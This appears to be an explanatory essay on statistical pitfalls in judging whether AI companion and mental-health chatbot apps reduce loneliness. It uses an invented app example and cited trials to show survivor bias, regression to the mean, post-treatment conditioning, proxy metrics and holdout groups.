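Suppose a company enrols 1,000 lonely people in a companion app. On a scale where higher scores mean more loneliness, they average 50 at the start and 47 eight weeks later. The 400 who still use the app average 44, and the 600 who left average 49. Another 1,000 people, equally lonely at the start, were randomly assigned to go without the app, and they average 46 after the same eight weeks.

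| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect of the app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All users, before and after | 47 − 50 | 3 points better |
| Active users, before and after | 44 − 50 | 6 points better |
| Active users against people without the app | 44 − 46 | 2 points better |
| Everyone given the app against people without it | 47 − 46 | 1 point worse |

Only the last row compares groups that random assignment made alike. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the effect in that row runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points worse, so a smaller trial could easily have missed the harm.

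### Improvement without the app

The people without the app improved by 4 points, probably because of regression to the mean. A loneliness score depends partly on a person's usual level and partly on how their week went. People are more likely to sign up for a companion app in a bad week, and the following weeks are usually better. Suppose the general population averages 40, and scores taken eight weeks apart have a correlation of 0.6. People who start at 50 will then average about 46 eight weeks later (40 + 0.6 × 10), even without help.

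*Smartphone App to Address Loneliness Among College Students* (Bruehlman-Senecal, Hook and colleagues, 2020) reports a real trial with a similar pattern. The app, Nod, suggests ways for first-year students to meet people and offers short exercises for reflecting on how it went. Several of the researchers worked for Hopelab, which co-developed Nod. They recruited extra students with high loneliness scores, then randomly assigned 100 students to get the app and 121 to wait four weeks. On a scale from 8 to 32, loneliness fell from 18.9 to 16.7 with the app and from 18.9 to 16.9 without it. Without the waiting group, the researchers would have had a 2-point improvement to report, even though the fall was probably due in part to regression to the mean and in part to students settling in.

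Outside events can also affect the scores. In *Changes in Quality of Life and Loneliness Among Middle-Aged and Older Adults*, a before-and-after study of a digital mental health programme, loneliness fell significantly among 39 people who enrolled before the Covid-19 pandemic. The overall change disappeared when the analysis included a few people who enrolled later.

A claim that users "improved by" some amount is a warning sign if the study had no comparison group. Researchers can fix this by recruiting a control group in the same way and at the same time as the users. If they can't, they can at least check whether users were already improving by measuring them two or three times before they start using the product.

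### Counting only the people who stayed

The 6-point gain comes from survivor bias, which arises when an analysis covers only the people who remained. As in the earlier example of an app with no effect, the people who stay may be those who would have recovered anyway. Eysenbach (2005), in *The Law of Attrition*, argued that in any trial of an online health product, a substantial share of people drop out or stop using the product, and that researchers should study this rather than gloss over it. *Attrition Revisited* separates people who stop using a product from people who stop answering the researchers. The invented company still has scores for everyone who stopped using its app. If those people had also stopped answering, the company would have only the average of 44.

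The choice of denominator can hide how many participants a study lost. *Anxiety Online* evaluated five automated treatment programmes that 2,235 people had started. Only 225 (10.1%) completed the assessment after 12 weeks. The paper also reports a completion rate of 69.9%, which excludes the 1,913 people who neither withdrew nor completed the assessment.

Even a randomised trial can bring the bias back by dropping people who used the product too little. *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages* reports a loneliness trial that used a waiting list for comparison. Among all 243 participants, 48% of those with human guidance, 41% of those with automated messages and 31% of those on the waiting list improved by more than measurement error would explain, but these differences were not significant. Among the 172 who completed both assessments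 and met the requirement to open at least four modules, the figures were 61%, 53% and 30%, and the difference was significant. These exclusions removed 69 of the 195 people given the programme but only two of the 48 on the waiting list. The programme may still have helped, since fewer people with human guidance got lonelier, even in the full sample.

One way to estimate a product's benefit is to compare users with non-users and adjust for how they differed beforehand. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, tested how well this works. They randomly offered a wellness programme to 3,300 of 4,834 employees at the University of Illinois, then estimated its effects twice, once from the random assignment and once by comparing employees who took up the offer with those who didn't.

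| First-year outcome | Participants against non-participants | After adjusting for earlier differences | From random assignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical spending per month | $137 lower | $104 lower | $18 higher |
| Days at the campus gym per year | 3.5 more | 2.2 more | 0.1 fewer |
| Left their job | 8.0 points less likely | 6.3 points less likely | 2.2 points less likely |

None of the estimates in the last column differs significantly from zero. The programme attracted people who were already healthier, and controlling for many variables removed only part of that difference. The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study's *Results* page also reports no significant effect on clinicians' measurements, such as cholesterol and blood pressure, after two years.

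Readers should be wary of results for "active users", "completers" or people who followed the "protocol", and should check whether the numbers add up to everyone who enrolled. Companies can avoid the problem by following up everyone, including those who left, and comparing them by the group they were randomly assigned to. If the 600 leavers in the invented case didn't reply to an email, the company could pay a random 100 of them to answer. That would estimate the average for all 600 to within about 2 points.

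### Adjusting for usage

An analyst at the company might object that the trial is unfair to the app because most people given it had stopped using it. The obvious solution is to compare active users with the control group, which makes the app look 2 points better than nothing. But the control group also contains people who would have stayed and people who would have left. Suppose these are their averages:

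| | Would stay active (400) | Would leave (600) | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the app | 44 | 49 | 47 |
| Without the app | 43 | 48 | 46 |

The app makes people 1 point lonelier, whether they keep using it or quit. Active users still score better than the whole control group because that group includes people who would have quit, and they are lonelier to begin with. Researchers can't identify those people because they were never given the app.

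Adding usage to a statistical model has the same problem. In a model with one term for getting the app and another for staying active, getting the app would appear to add 3 points of loneliness (49 − 46) and staying active would appear to remove 5 (44 − 49). The company might conclude that it only needs to keep people active, even though staying active helped no one.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains that random assignment balances the groups, but selecting or adjusting for anything the treatment may have changed can unbalance them again and bias the result in either direction. In one example, researchers told some people that Donald Trump had endorsed a judge, which lowered support for the judge by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. After mentioning the endorsement, the researchers asked people how close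 they felt to the judge's politics. Among those who felt close, the endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. But the endorsement had changed who felt close, so the people in this subgroup who had heard about it were much more conservative than those who hadn't. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals, 35 made an error of this kind.

In the Nod trial, students who completed more of the app's challenges had larger drops in loneliness, although the app had no detectable effect overall. The first version of the report by Fang and colleagues also conditioned on usage in describing how the effects of voice chatbots changed among heavy users.

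Readers can spot this error by checking whether researchers measured each control variable or subgroup before or after people got the product. To learn who benefits, researchers should ask people questions beforehand, such as how much they expect to use the product. To measure the effect of usage itself, they should randomly assign people different amounts of use.

The calculation used earlier for students with access to AI gives the effect on active users without comparing them with everyone else. If the app had no effect on the people who left, the 40% who stayed were 2.5 points worse off on average (1 ÷ 0.4). That assumption is doubtful for people who used the app for several weeks before leaving.

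### Who answers, when and with what help

Suppose the app shows a rating button in week eight. Of the 400 people still using it, 100 press the button, and 90 of them give a thumbs up. The company can truthfully advertise 90% approval, but it has heard from only a tenth of the 1,000 people who enrolled. If everyone else disliked the app, the true figure would be 9%, and if everyone else liked it, 99%. An approval percentage reported without a response rate is a warning sign of this problem. The company should survey a random sample of everyone who ever enrolled and follow up with those who don't answer.

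Even with a good response rate, users' opinions of a product don't show whether it helped them. In the Nod trial, 97 of the 100 students with the app rated it, and 76% of them agreed that it gave them sound advice, but only 41% said they had used what they learned in daily life.

The timing of questions also matters. If a chat with the companion lowers loneliness by 5 points for an hour, active users surveyed as they close the app will average 39, which is 11 points below where they started. This is partly why the companion trials described earlier disagreed. Loneliness fell straight after a chat, but UBC's two-week trial detected no lasting drop.

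Readers can often spot the problem in a questionnaire's wording, because "How lonely do you feel right now?" measures something different from a question about the past two weeks. Researchers can fix it by questioning both groups on the same schedule, whether or not participants have just used the product. Zhao and colleagues did this with short questionnaires on the days between their main surveys.

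Testing users while they have the product can make it look more beneficial than it is. Suppose an app claims to teach conversation skills and scores users on a role-play in which it suggests what to say. Scores will rise even if users can't start a conversation without it. Readers can check where the test took place and what help was available. A fair test would put users in a new situation without the app, include a control group, and be scored by someone who doesn't know who had the app.

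### Short trials and weak comparisons

New products attract attention because they are new. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users in each group. One group saw a special page about new features when they first opened an updated application. Page views fell significantly in the first week, but the effect was no longer detectable by the end of the third. The invented app's effect could have faded in the same way. If its users averaged 45 after one week and the control group 48, a one-week trial would have shown a 3-point benefit, even though the app's users were 1 point worse off than the control group by week eight.

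An effect can also grow or change direction over a much longer period. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects examples from a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. In one experiment, Facebook showed some users fewer notifications, keeping only the relevant ones. These users spent less time on the platform than the control group at first, but more after a year. In another, Facebook switched off some of its filters for clickbait and other low-quality posts. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

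A trial should last about as long as the benefit it is supposed to establish. If that is too expensive, measuring several times during the trial will show whether the effect is fading, which a single measurement at the end can't do.

A weak comparison group can make even a harmful app look good. If the people without the invented app had known they were on a waiting list, some might have put off joining a club because they expected help. If they had averaged 48 instead of 46, the app would have looked 1 point better than going without it.

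The size of a chatbot's effect seems to depend heavily on the comparison. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* lists an effect on depression of 1.53 SD in a before-and-after study, 0.98 SD against a waiting list and 0.44 SD against a self-help e-book. These figures come from different studies, so the comparison group may not explain all of the difference. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials with university students. Chatbots reduced depression and anxiety by about 0.4 SD compared with a waiting list or other low-intensity control. In two trials that compared one chatbot with another, there was no reliable difference, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

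A trial can compare a product with both an existing alternative and no product. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. On a common depression questionnaire, the therapy chatbot group did 0.47 SD better than the group with no chatbot, and the ChatGPT group did 0.44 SD better. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two chatbots. Still, someone who already has ChatGPT would learn more from comparing the two chatbots than from comparing the therapy chatbot with no chatbot.

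### Choosing among many outcomes

Suppose the company had measured 20 outcomes, and the app had no effect on any of them. At the usual 5% significance level, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). If that outcome were sleep, the company could announce that its app improves sleep and leave out the other results.

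Kuta and colleagues found that the therapy chatbot was only 0.25 SD better than no treatment on a second depression questionnaire, and the difference wasn't significant. They reported both results, but a company could have published only the favourable one. Reviews that combine many studies can also find different effects on related outcomes. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found an improvement of 0.40 SD in depression and almost none in anxiety (0.03 SD), whereas Shao and colleagues found similar improvements in both.

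The best defence is to register a public plan before the trial that names the main outcome. Readers can then check whether the published paper has dropped or moved any outcomes. Researchers who want to test many outcomes can report them all and raise the standard of evidence for each. Jones and colleagues did this with 42 outcomes and found two significant effects after a year. More employees in the treatment group had had a health screening at some point, which the programme offered, and more believed that management cared about health and safety.

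Testing subgroups also gives researchers more chances to find a favorable result. Bruehlman-Senecal and colleagues found that Nod seemed to protect students who started out more depressed or lonelier. They had expected vulnerable students to benefit more, and the pattern appeared in several outcomes, so it deserves another trial. The finding would be much less convincing if they had found it by searching dozens of subgroups.

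### Checking a metric against past experiments

Companies can't run a long trial for every change to a product. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most industry experiments last two weeks or less. To predict later results from these short tests, some companies use a surrogate index, a method developed by Susan Athey and co-authors. It works in three steps:

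1. Using data on past users, build a model that predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term measures, such as visits and session length.
2. In a new experiment, use the model to predict the outcome for each person.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the method assumes that the new experiment is properly randomised and that the short-term measures relate to the outcome in the same way among past users and in the experiment. It also assumes that the product change affects the outcome only through the short-term measures, which is Prentice's fourth condition for a valid surrogate.

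In the invented app, active users are 5 points less lonely than those who left because different kinds of people stay and leave. An index built on this data would still predict that keeping people active reduces loneliness. If a new feature raised the share of active users from 40% to 50%, the index would forecast a half-point fall in average loneliness (0.1 × 5), but the feature might have no effect or make people lonelier. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden differences between users can lead a company to adopt changes that raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention.

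A better check uses the company's past experiments. Suppose it has 50 in which it measured both weekly use and loneliness six months later. For each one, it can calculate the effect on both measures. If the changes that raised use most also reduced loneliness most, weekly use is a reasonable proxy for reduced loneliness when the company tests similar changes in future.

Chance can also create a false pattern. If one group happens to contain more people who are sociable and fond of the app, it will show both higher use and lower loneliness, even when the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to address this by randomly splitting each experiment's participants in two. The company estimates the effect on use from one half and the effect on loneliness from the other, so a chance imbalance in one half doesn't distort both estimates.

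*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes using past experiments to count how often a metric raises a false alarm, misses a real effect or points in the wrong direction. The last error is the most worrying for a companion app, because it means releasing a change that harms users. In the experiments that *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) analysed, the metrics that reacted most quickly to a change tended to be worse at detecting its long-term effect. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) therefore combines several metrics, weighting them by how well they have worked before. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) gives the true outcome more weight as experiments get larger, and recommends fewer, larger experiments when the proxies are poor.

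Most of this research is seriously limited as evidence of benefit because its long-term outcome is usually retention or revenue. A company that shows that this week's use predicts next year's use has only checked one engagement metric against another. To check this week's use against loneliness, the company would have to run dozens of experiments and ask participants months later how lonely they are. Few companies have enough long experiments even for commercial outcomes, and the ones they have include few harmful changes because teams stop obviously bad experiments early.

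### Holdout groups and repeat audits

A long-term holdout is a small, randomly chosen group that goes without a feature, or a whole product, after everyone else has it. The invented company could ask new sign-ups whether they would accept a chance of waiting six months, randomly choose a small share of those who agree to wait, and then survey both those who waited and those who got the app immediately. Taking the app away from existing users would be quicker, but its effects might persist after they stopped using it, which could hide what the app had done to them.

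A company would need answers from about 800 people in the holdout to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, provided it also surveyed many more users. A company as large as Talkie's owner would hardly notice the lost usage, but a start-up with 5,000 users would have to turn away about a sixth of them.

Holdouts have other drawbacks. Engineers must maintain two versions, and people in the holdout may go without something useful. They may also install a rival app, and the comparison then measures the benefit over that rival, not over having no companion. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, reports that companies often leave holdouts running for a long time and end them without learning anything. It recommends them only for a clear question, such as whether an effect will last. Whether a companion app leaves people less lonely is a clear question, but a company can answer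 it with a holdout only if it surveys people about loneliness as well as logging their visits.

Even a metric that has passed these checks can stop working once teams try to raise it. A workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues the example of a company that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises because of the notification, so it no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before. The winner in the earlier calculation with 100 app variants was likewise selected partly for its pull.

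The company should therefore repeat the audit after optimising for a while. It could take a random sample of the changes it has released, test each against the older version, and measure loneliness as well as use. If the benefit per extra minute were smaller than in the original experiments, that would mean teams had started raising use in ways that help people less. Replacing a chatbot's underlying model is another good reason to repeat the audit, because the past experiments tested a different product.

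### When usage data are enough

Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that short-term and long-term effects are usually in the same direction. At Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Reversals are probably overrepresented in published work because they are interesting. Current usage is often good enough for a company to predict whether a change will raise future usage.

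Usage can also be enough to judge benefit when using the product is nearly the same as benefiting from it. For example, a company doesn't need to survey people's wellbeing before fixing a fault that stops its map app from opening. Usage is also a reasonable guide when past experiments have linked it to the outcome and the new change is similar to those tested. It is a poor guide for new products, radical redesigns, and changes to notifications or emotional tone that could make people stay without helping them.

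When usage isn't enough, a simple alternative is to measure the long-term outcome itself early. Workshop participants agreed that this is often hard to beat, though they were discussing commercial metrics, and loneliness may behave differently. A company that wants to know how lonely its users will be in a year could start by asking a random sample of them, and a control group, how lonely they are after a month.
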